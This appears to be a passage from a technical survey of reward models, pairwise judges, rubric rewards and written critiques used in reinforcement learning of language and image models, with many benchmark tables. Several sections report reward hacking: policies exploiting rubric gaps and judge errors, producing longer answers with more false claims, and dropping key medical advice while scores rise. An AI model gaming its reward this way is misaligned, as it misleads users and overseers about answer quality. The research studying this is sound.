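The near-identical scores have a standard deviation of 0.007, and dividing by it turns a gap of 0.01 into an advantage of 1.41. The policy changes as much as it would if image 4 were excellent and image 1 terrible. Errors of 0.02 can reverse the direction of the update. Random errors partly cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias in the reward model shifts the policy in its direction. When the researchers trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on scores from the reward model UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. With another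 reward model, HPSv2, the colours became garish after about 160 steps. The reward kept rising in both cases.

The replacement is a tournament within the group. A judge looks at every pair of images and picks the better one, and each image's reward is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of the other images that image } i \text{ beats}}{n - 1}$$

If the judge consistently ranks the four images from 4 down to 1, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

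Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to this wider spread of rewards. That explanation is incomplete, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages in a group a standard deviation of 1 however widely the rewards are spread, unless all the rewards are equal. Four equally good images that the judge ranks by chance would still produce a full-sized update. The win rate does limit the influence of one exceptional score. In a group of eight, an image that the reward model greatly overrates can have an advantage of up to 2.65 under raw scores, but at most 1.53 under win rates when the other images also fall into a clear order. The judge may also order the images more accurately if it sees both images in each comparison.

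A developer could instead skip the division so that a gap of 0.01 stays small, as Yang and colleagues did when they trained the GRRM judge. *Pref-GRPO* argues that with smaller updates, training would still push the policy toward unreliable scores, only more slowly. This objection is fair when the reward model has a consistent bias, but a judge that compares outputs can have one too.

An experiment with five versions of the image model shows how much each change contributed. UniGenBench and GenEval test whether an image contains what the user requested, and the last column is an automated beauty score.

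| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 59.3 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 67.3 | 6.31 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 6.52 |

Turning the same scores into win rates added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, though it also reduced the drift towards dark images. Direct comparisons by a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, added another 5.1 points, but some of that gain may come from using a better judge rather than from comparing. The largest improvements were in rendering text and in requests that need logical reasoning, where an image is often plainly wrong, so the experiment is better evidence about following instructions than about excellence.

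The aesthetic score is higher for the HPSv2 version than for the starting model, although the researchers describe the HPSv2 version's images as oversaturated. Because the score misses such visible damage, it can't establish that the images in the last row are more beautiful.

### Ratings or comparisons as training data

Reward models learn from human judgements, so a developer also has to decide whether to collect ratings or comparisons. The HelpSteer2-Preference data are useful for evaluating this choice because the same annotators rated and compared the same pairs of answers. Wang and colleagues, who collected the data, trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of judgement and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer. They describe RewardBench's Chat-Hard category as a choice between a good answer and a great one.

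| Training data | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, weighted by preference strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Ratings and weighted comparisons performed about equally well. The margin of error on a test of this size is roughly a point, so even the combined model's lead is uncertain. Comparisons with and without preference strength differed more clearly, especially on Chat-Hard. Reducing "slightly better" and "much better" labels to "better" before training seems to hurt the model most when the answers are good.

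Seeing both answers does not always help a judge. In the same study, a model trained to read two answers and name the better one scored at most 90.0 on RewardBench, below all four models in the table. The researchers suspect that this task is harder to learn because the model has to assess both answers and weigh them in one go. Asking it to reproduce the annotators' written reasons as well lowered the overall score to 88.1, but raised the Chat-Hard score from 80.0 to 82.2.

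Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used the same data with 40 smaller language models and found that ratings generally gave much higher scores than comparisons. On RewardBench, Gemma-2-9B scored 88.1 with ratings and 72.3 with comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.2 and 68.7, and Phi-3.5-mini scored 78.1 and 59.3. A few models went against the trend, such as Phi-3-small, which scored 72.4 with ratings and 74.1 with comparisons.

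The experiment's design explains much of the contrast with the 70-billion-parameter models. Ahrabian and colleagues used comparisons without preference strength, the weakest version in the earlier study, so each of the roughly 6,800 training pairs supplied one bit of information. The ratings covered about 20,000 answers, each with five numbers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The rated answers included pairs left out of the comparison data because annotators showed no clear preference. The rating models also benefited from some comparisons, because the researchers combined the five predicted numbers into one score using the weights that best reproduced human preferences on a separate set of pairs. The experiment shows that a small model learns more from rich annotations than from sparse ones, but it does not show that ratings are better than comparisons.

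Ahrabian and colleagues add that the gap is much smaller for stronger models, such as Gemma-2-9B. This is hard to see in their own results, where the gap is 15.8 points for Gemma-2-9B and 2.8 for Gemma-2B, one of the weakest models.

Whatever the benchmark shows, ratings have the practical advantage that a model trained on them predicts scores with a fixed meaning, where 4 is a perfectly helpful answer and 0 a useless one. A developer can therefore filter by a threshold to keep only excellent answers for a training set. With a Bradley–Terry model, the developer can only keep the best of several answers to each request.

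### High scores on an old test

RewardBench dates from early 2024 and no longer separates good reward models well. In its easiest category, nearly all of the 40 small models scored above 89% when trained on ratings. Even Chat-Hard only loosely tests whether a model can tell great answers from good ones. Four of its six parts come from an adversarial collection, where the worse answer looks attractive but is based on a misreading of the request. In two of those parts and one other, GPT-4 rather than a person decided which answer was better. The choice of labeller affects the ranking. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B beat Wang and colleagues' best model by 11 to 19 points on the parts GPT-4 labelled, but by at most 2 points on the parts people labelled.

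Results on newer tests are less favorable. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects results on several of them. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model's scores respond to small changes in content but not to changes in style. One part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) uses 10,200 pairs that Chatbot Arena visitors voted on.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
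| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 56.6 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 93.6 | 90.3 | 66.8 |
| IRPM-32B | 87.3 | 79.6 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 81.7 | – | 68.3 |

The reward model that scored highest on RewardBench did little better than guessing at predicting human votes, and the one that scored lowest predicted them best. Visitors disagree with one another, so no model should be expected to match every vote, but the range from 57% to 68% shows that some models predict the votes better than others. Of the tests compared here, the Arena votes come closest to a choice between good answers, because visitors find most answers acceptable. RM-Bench and the other tests mostly measure whether a model can spot the wrong answer. Together with the weak results on RMGAP, where models pick the best of four answers, these results suggest that current reward models are much worse at ranking good answers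 than at catching bad ones.

### What comparing costs

Scoring $n$ outputs individually takes $n$ calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$ calls, or twice that if each pair is run in both orders.

| Outputs per request | Scoring alone | Every pair once | Every pair in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

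The waiting time grows more slowly than the number of calls because a server can process many at once. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, comparing images in groups of eight took 7 seconds per training step, while scoring them took 3. With groups of 16, comparing took 22 seconds and scoring took 5. A judge that explains its choice needs more computation because it may write hundreds of word fragments for every pair, while an ordinary reward model does about as much computation as a language model does to write one.

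Developers can avoid comparing every pair of outputs by running a knockout tournament or comparing each output with one common reference. Song and colleagues point out that researchers have not measured how much accuracy such shortcuts lose. GRRM needs only one call per group, but it was trained on groups of at most four, and Yang and colleagues warn that its accuracy may fall with much larger ones.

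Comparing two outputs also makes the verdict depend on which is shown first. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models compare pairs of edited images from the MMRB2 benchmark, then repeated the comparisons after reversing the order within each pair.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% |
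| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% |

A judge that tossed a coin would change its verdict half the time when the order of the images was swapped. Qwen3.5-9B changed its verdict slightly more often, which means it tended to pick whichever image was in a particular position. When a verdict changes with the order, the judge is right once and wrong once, so the verdicts that stayed the same work out to be correct about 71% of the time for the two better judges and 53% for Qwen3.5-9B. Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only the stable verdicts therefore makes a decent judge more accurate, but it doubles the number of judgments and discards a quarter or more of the pairs, probably the close ones.

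If the order is random, the bias mostly turns into noise, and training can tolerate some of that. *Pref-GRPO* also tested training with 10% of the verdicts reversed at random. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the 63.6 from training on raw scores. Random ordering would have a similar effect to reversing about 13% of the verdicts with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and about 27% with Qwen3.5-9B. The 27% is well beyond what the paper tested.

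The remaining drawback of comparison is that it doesn't measure absolute quality. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GRRM may give a high score to the best of four bad translations. This matters less during group-relative training, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average score. Four translations that score 1, 1, 2 and 2 out of 10 have the same advantages as four that score 8, 8, 9 and 9. Absolute quality matters more when the developer must decide whether an output is fit to deliver, or which requests the model handles badly. A separate pass/fail check can measure it.

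### Training on pairs and scoring alone

A judge could in principle learn fine distinctions by training on pairs of outputs and still score each output alone in use. Bai and colleagues argue for this in their work on images. They point out that two edited pictures may both follow the instructions and deserve high marks, yet people clearly prefer the one whose new object fits the lighting of the scene. Training on separate scores does little to teach the judge that difference, whereas a pair shows it directly.

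If the judge's reward grows with how far it scores the preferred picture above the other, it earns more reward by widening the gap even after the order is right. On a scale with fixed ends, the scores then drift towards the top and bottom. In the notices example, C would end up near 0 because D beats it, and the developer could no longer tell C from the notice with the wrong day. Bai and colleagues observed this polarisation in training, and Song and colleagues saw a language model's training collapse under a similar reward.

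Both groups solved the problem by giving no extra reward for widening a gap that is already large enough. The judge scores each of the two outputs several times, separately, and each score is rewarded if it lies on the correct side of the other output's average. Suppose it scores D at 8, 9, 7 and 8, for an average of 8, and C at 8, 7, 7 and 6, for an average of 7. The three scores for D above 7 and the three scores for C below 8 are rewarded, but the 7 for D and the 8 for C are not. A 9 for D earns no more than an 8, so the reward doesn't encourage the judge to push D to 10 or C to 0. Developers can also require a minimum gap.

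In Bai and colleagues' experiments, this step raised a 9-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on MMRB2 from 65.8% to 67.9% for generated images and from 53.0% to 58.2% for edited ones. Most of the judge's total improvement came earlier, from training on about 48,000 examples with detailed assessments and scores. The figures for generated images exclude pairs that the judge scored as ties, which makes any judge that often gives equal scores look more accurate.

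Scoring alone was also less accurate on the edited images. Before either stage of training, Qwen3.5-9B picked the preferred picture 51.4% of the time when it compared the two, but only 30.9% when it scored them separately. A result so far below 50% suggests that many of its scores were tied. After both stages, it was more accurate scoring pictures separately than it had originally been comparing them. It still trailed Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is eight times as large and reached 65.8% by comparing.

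Finer scores didn't clearly lead to better pictures. When Bai and colleagues used their judge to train an image editor, the spread of rewards within a group shrank by 15% over 300 steps, compared with 51% under an older judge, EditScore-72B, so the policy kept getting distinct scores for longer. Yet the two trained editors scored almost the same, at 4.52 and 4.51 on one benchmark and 8.33 and 8.31 on another. Group-relative training rescales the rewards anyway, so the remaining spread helps only if it reflects real differences in quality. The new judge's main advantage here is that it achieved the same result with an eighth of the parameters.

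Song and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the formats with IRPM, their version for text, because they trained 32-billion-parameter judges of each kind on the same 21,000 pairs. JudgeBench contains 350 difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model, scoring alone | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
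| Written comparisons | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM, written assessments, scoring alone | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

IRPM did almost as well on average as the judge that compared answers, but their strengths differed. The comparing judge did better on RM-Bench, where the answers differ in small details that are easier to find side by side.

IRPM still gave equal scores to 8.2% of pairs across the benchmarks. Averaging two separate assessments of each answer cut this to 2.3%, and averaging eight cut it to 0.5%. Accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 79.6% with two assessments and 81.4% with eight. Averaging breaks a tie only if the judge's scores vary between assessments. If it gives both notices 10 every time, they remain tied after eight assessments.

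For eight answers per request, IRPM needs eight assessments, while RRM, a judge that compares answers, made 32 comparisons. Computing rewards took 210 seconds per training step with IRPM and 560 with RM-R1, another comparing judge. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train but saved 61 hours when Song and colleagues used it to train a policy. With four assessments per answer, IRPM takes as much computation as comparing. The policy trained this way answered 56.6% of questions correctly on parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, up from 47.9% before training. It also did better than the policy trained with RM-R1.

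However, MMLU-Pro has right and wrong answers, and Song and colleagues had removed weak preferences from their training data, much as Meta filtered out similar answers for Llama 3. Removing the weak preferences raised accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench by about two points, but benchmarks built around mistakes can't show whether the judge became worse at telling excellent answers from very good ones.

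## Training experiments with rubrics, written critiques and measured results

The judges in the last section mostly gave one overall verdict. A rubric gives the reasons for a verdict in advance, and a written critique gives them afterwards. With a measured result, such as a program's running time, the developer may not need a judge. These signals can carry more information about excellence than complaints do, but training with rubrics has sometimes made answers worse.

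### How strong answers tie

In rubric training, an automated judge checks an answer against each criterion and replies yes or no. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $v_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the usual reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Notice D meets all four of the manager's criteria, which are worth 5, 2, 2 and 1 points, so its reward is 10/10, or 1. Suppose the model writes a fifth notice, E, that matches D but also warns residents not to start a washing machine just before 9. E is better, but its reward is also 1. Both notices meet every criterion, so changing the weights can't separate them, and the manager needs a new criterion.

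*RuACT* (2026) measured how often criteria stop separating answers. The researchers recorded 122,768 cases of one criterion applied to a group of answers while training the small model Qwen3-4B on medical questions. Every answer passed in 36% of the cases and every answer failed in another 25%, so 61% of the cases contributed nothing to the advantages. For the cases where every answer passed, a separate automated judge scored the same answers on the same criterion from 0 to 1, and gave them different scores 71% of the time. This test is lenient because any variation counted, and an inconsistent judge would produce some variation by itself.

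### Asking what separates the two best answers

Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem traced over-optimisation to errors among the best outputs, developed a way to find the missing criteria:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the request and writes an initial rubric of yes-or-no criteria, with weights from 1 to 3.
2. Strong models write a pool of candidate answers.
3. A judge scores every candidate with the current rubric.
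4. GPT-4.1 reads the two highest-scoring candidates and revises the rubric to separate them. It can add, rewrite, split or delete criteria.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat with the new rubric, which may put different candidates at the top.

In one example, the request described a girl with eye pain, chills and double vision. Two answers gave the right diagnosis, a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then added one criterion for recommending an urgent scan and another for naming further nerves that the clot might affect. Only one answer met these criteria, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. The revised rubric gives no credit for a strength of the lower-scoring answer, its explanation of how an infection near the nose could spread backwards through veins without valves. The final order therefore depended on which differences GPT-4.1 turned into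 criteria.

The candidates come from stronger models because the policy in training rarely writes excellent answers. A reward model can't easily learn from these stronger answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on health answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting policy won 22.4% of its comparisons, compared with 26.8% when the reward model was trained on the policy's own answers. They suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of the stronger answers. A rubric is less prone to this problem because it gives credit only for what its criteria cover.

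To test the rubrics, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same model. The "good" pairs of candidates came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pool from 16 leading models.

| Training | Win rate, general requests | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | HealthBench score |
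|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 0.172 |
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% | 0.300 |
| Initial rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four diverse great pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

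The initial rubric did worse than plain imitation in two of the three fields. Refining it with a pair of good answers helped little, and most of the gain came from using great answers and repeating the refinement. The evidence for diversity is weaker. Its largest effect on a win rate was 3 points, in health, and a difference that size could be chance with 1,000 test requests.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often each rubric's ranking of two answers matched GPT-4.1's direct preference between them. Strong pairs came from Qwen3-8B and weak pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base.

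| Rubric | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four diverse great pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refinement helped most on the strong pairs, as intended. Ties counted as errors, as they did for the hard translations in the last section, so the initial rubric could score 40.3% without being worse than a coin toss. Some of the rise to 49.2% may come from breaking ties rather than from ordering the other pairs better.

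In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubric, or on one refined with a single pair, peaked early and declined quickly. Models trained on rubrics refined with several diverse pairs began to over-optimise much later. This fits the theorem, but the refined rubrics were also slightly more accurate on weak pairs, which may have helped.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that disagreements between two models wouldn't affect the comparison of rubrics. The experiment shows that refined rubrics pass more of GPT-4.1's preferences on to the policy, but people might not see the same improvement. The HealthBench scores are more independent because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria.

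### Rubrics written without seeing any answers

Someone who writes a rubric after seeing only the request has to guess what will separate the answers. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that such rubrics made a small judge less accurate. Qwen3-8B picked the best answer in 57.0% of cases on RewardBench 2, but only 50.6% when it first wrote a rubric from the request and then followed it. The accuracy of the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%.

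The researchers had a language model classify a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures, and it attributed 34% to missing criteria and 24% to rigid or irrelevant ones. Yue and colleagues instead use a reusable guide for each subject area that covers what to look for and how to compare answers. A language model drafts several versions after studying 100 judged cases, and the developer keeps the one that works best. With these guides, Qwen3-8B reached 70.5%. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, this one bases its guidance on real answers.

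*RuACT* uses fewer resources to create new distinctions. When every answer meets a criterion, a language model proposes narrower ones, and training keeps up to three that separate the current answers. The original criterion keeps half its weight, and the new ones share the other half. For example, "Gives practical advice", worth 2 points in the manager's rubric, might become 1 point for any practical advice, half a point for telling residents to fill a jug and half a point for the warning about washing machines. Notice E would then score half a point more than Notice D.

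The new criteria matched an independent automated judge's assessments of quality 60.8% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the original ones. The gain is small, and a criterion can easily separate answers on something trivial. Splitting criteria raised Qwen3-4B's average over four benchmarks from 56.5% under ordinary rubric training to 57.3%.

The average reached 59.1% when training also addressed the criteria that every answer failed. The model could usually meet these criteria when the request stated them. In a test on 100 such cases, adding the criterion to the request raised the share of answers that met it from 1% to 91%. *RuACT* trains the model to give higher probability to the words that become more likely when the criterion is included, so that later requests don't need to state it. However, all four benchmarks score answers with rubrics, so they may reward some of the same faults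 as the training.

### Higher scores, worse answers

A model can raise its rubric score by exploiting gaps in the rubric or mistakes by the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions and had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check its answers.

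With the weak judge GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose steeply, but the panel's scores soon levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. In medicine, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The judge's common mistakes included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, largely avoided this problem, and the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

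A better judge didn't make up for what the rubric left out. When the panel models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of requests. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a 7-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

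Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to an imbalance in the criteria. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those for what an answer should contain held 90.2% of the weight, while those that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content held only 8.6%. The manager can easily list what a notice should mention, but not every way it could be tedious or misleading. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also grew longer and contained more false claims. The researchers caution that these are correlations, and they didn't test whether a different balance of criteria would prevent the decline.

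Refining rubrics with great answers might even add to the imbalance. Zhang and colleagues classified their revisions and found that 56.5% of those that introduced penalties came from good pairs and 43.5% from great pairs, presumably because great answers contain fewer faults to penalise. Their HealthBench results also deserve some caution, since "include" criteria hold 76% of the weight in that benchmark.

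### Is adding up the points to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a different explanation. Under a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a notice gives the wrong day, but puts it in the first line and includes the practical advice and the phone number. It scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 out of 10, the same as notice B, which has the right day and hours.

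The researchers measured this incentive before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore raise its reward by dropping the key advice and adding a technical term.

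They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score its answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
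| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary rubric training raised coverage by about a fifth but halved appropriateness. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

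The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. This recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points of appropriateness. Using the judge's single overall score for the whole rubric is a much simpler change and did almost as well. Neither method came close to the untrained model's appropriateness, because a policy can still earn credit by adding material that satisfies another group. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

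These results support the argument about adding up scores, but they don't rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Changing only the aggregation recovered about a third of the loss in medicine and much less in science. ProRubric's failure clauses add the kind of "avoid" condition that Mahmoud and colleagues found missing. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, not much more than the variation between training runs.

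In medicine, imitation did better than any of these rewards. After fine-tuning on example answers from the collection that supplied the rubrics, the same model scored 66.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 on HealthBench, slightly above ProRubric's 34.7 on HealthBench. But it lost about 5 points on tests of medical and scientific knowledge. A developer who already has excellent answers should probably try imitating them before using them to write rubrics.

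### When rubric training works

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared the rubric-trained and untrained models without using a rubric. Whether training made the answers worse depended on the field.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
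| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges almost always preferred the trained model in writing, but their verdicts in science were nearly opposite, so a developer who used only one judge could draw the wrong conclusion about an entire field. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but they suggest that models may work extra material into a text instead of adding it at the end.

Zhang and colleagues' judge didn't see a rubric either, and in health it preferred the trained model far more often than the untrained one. The difference in starting models probably explains some of the contrast with Mahmoud and colleagues' results. Qwen3-8B-Base won only 10.8% of its comparisons before training, so it had a lot of basic skill to gain, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues began with a model that already followed instructions well. Zhang and colleagues also told their judge to ignore length, the most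 visible side effect of rubric training.

Evidence from human raters is scarce. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) reports that rubric training raised Qwen3-14B's score on HealthBench's heart-related questions from 0.362 to 0.502. An independent clinician rated 61% of responses clinically acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. These ratings are reassuring about safety, but they don't show how many responses were excellent, or whether the clinician would have preferred them to the model's responses before rubric training.

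### Other ways to combine criteria

Several researchers let the most important criteria override the rest. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), an answer gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. Other criteria count only if the answer passes this test. If the correct day and hours are essential, the notice with the wrong day scores 0 and B still scores 5. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, applies a similar rule to "pitfall" criteria. An answer that makes a listed mistake loses its credit for everything else.

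Grouping criteria can produce a wrong ranking that a gate on one criterion would prevent. Suppose the manager puts "correct day and hours" and "in the first line" in one group worth 7 points, and the advice and the phone number in another worth 3. B has the time in its fourth line and no advice, so it fails both groups and gets 0. The notice with the wrong day gets 3 and now ranks above B.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat the rubric like an exam. Item response theory, which test designers use to score examinees, assumes that the probability of passing question $j$ rises with ability. In its standard two-parameter form, with the quality $q$ of an answer in place of ability,

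$$P(\text{answer meets criterion } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(q - b_j)}}$$

where $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ measures how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. The reward comes from the value of $q$ that the pattern of verdicts suggests, so a criterion that good and bad answers meet equally often has little influence, whatever weight its author gave it. Yazdani and colleagues report an average gain of 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO, and gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard medical and scientific criteria. The model assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. That assumption would fail if, for instance, brief answers and thorough answers were both excellent in different ways.

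No method of combining verdicts can separate D from E if both satisfy the whole rubric, or penalise a fault that no criterion covers and no judge checks for. Developers therefore also need to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This probability rose and fell with the panel's scores. In every run, it peaked within 100 training steps of the best panel score, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end.

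### What a written critique adds

Outputs with very different problems can get the same score. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typos, which might both get 0.8. The manager likewise rated both notices B and C 4, but the critiques ("Put the time first" and "Tell people to store water") call for different changes.

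The simplest way to train on critiques is to have a model revise text in response to them. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to criticise summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model used each critique to write five revisions, then picked the one that seemed to follow the critique best. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 5,000 of these revisions, without showing it the critiques, so that it would write the better version on its first attempt.

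Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The critiques had a modest effect. Evaluators preferred a revision to the original 63.9% of the time when the model had seen a critique, and 59.4% when it had tried to improve the text without one.

Adding comparisons helped much more. The researchers trained a reward model on annotators' choices between summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 outputs from the fine-tuned model. Those summaries beat human-written summaries 50.8% of the time. Critiques helped the model write better candidates, and comparisons helped choose among them. Part of the gain must also come from having 64 attempts.

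### Training a model to expect praise

Luo and colleagues train a *feedback-conditional policy*. The model first writes answers, and a reviewer writes a critique of each one. The model then learns to reproduce each answer when given its critique followed by the request. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns what kind of answer goes with a critique such as "incoherent and incomplete". When someone uses the model, the developer supplies a favourable critique in advance, and the model writes an answer to match.

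If training works perfectly, the policy becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(c \mid x, y)$$

where $c$ is the critique. The model multiplies each answer's starting probability by the probability that the reviewer would write $c$ about it. Suppose the manager would write "Ready to post" about B 10% of the time, C 20%, D 90% and A never. The starting model writes A, B and C 30% of the time each and D 10%. With "Ready to post" as the condition, it would write D 50% of the time, C 33% and B 17%.

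If the manager wrote "Fine" about every notice without an error, conditioning on "Fine" would produce B and C 43% of the time each and D 14%, the same as under failure-only feedback. A model can therefore learn excellence from critiques only if reviewers praise excellent answers differently from adequate ones.

GPT-5-nano reviewed answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained. Qwen first trained on existing answers, then repeatedly wrote new ones conditioned on favourable critiques and received fresh feedback on them. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO using numerical scores from the same reviewer. After the initial stage, it solved 68.5% of MATH500 problems when conditioned on favourable critiques but only 17.1% when conditioned on unfavourable ones, which shows that it had learned to use the critiques.

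On these tests, written critiques worked about as well as numerical scores. But mathematics problems have right and wrong answers, and critiques should help most on tasks where answers differ in kind as well as degree. Training also became unstable when favourable critiques praised concise answers, because the model wrote shorter answers, received more such praise, and shortened them again. The researchers had to remove comments about length.

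Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, returned to revision but combined it with reinforcement learning. The model answers, reads a critique and revises. Training then makes good revisions more likely as first answers. The advantage of a revision is its reward minus the average reward of the *first* attempts:

$$\text{advantage}_i = r(\text{revision}_i) - \text{mean}\big(r(\text{first attempts})\big)$$

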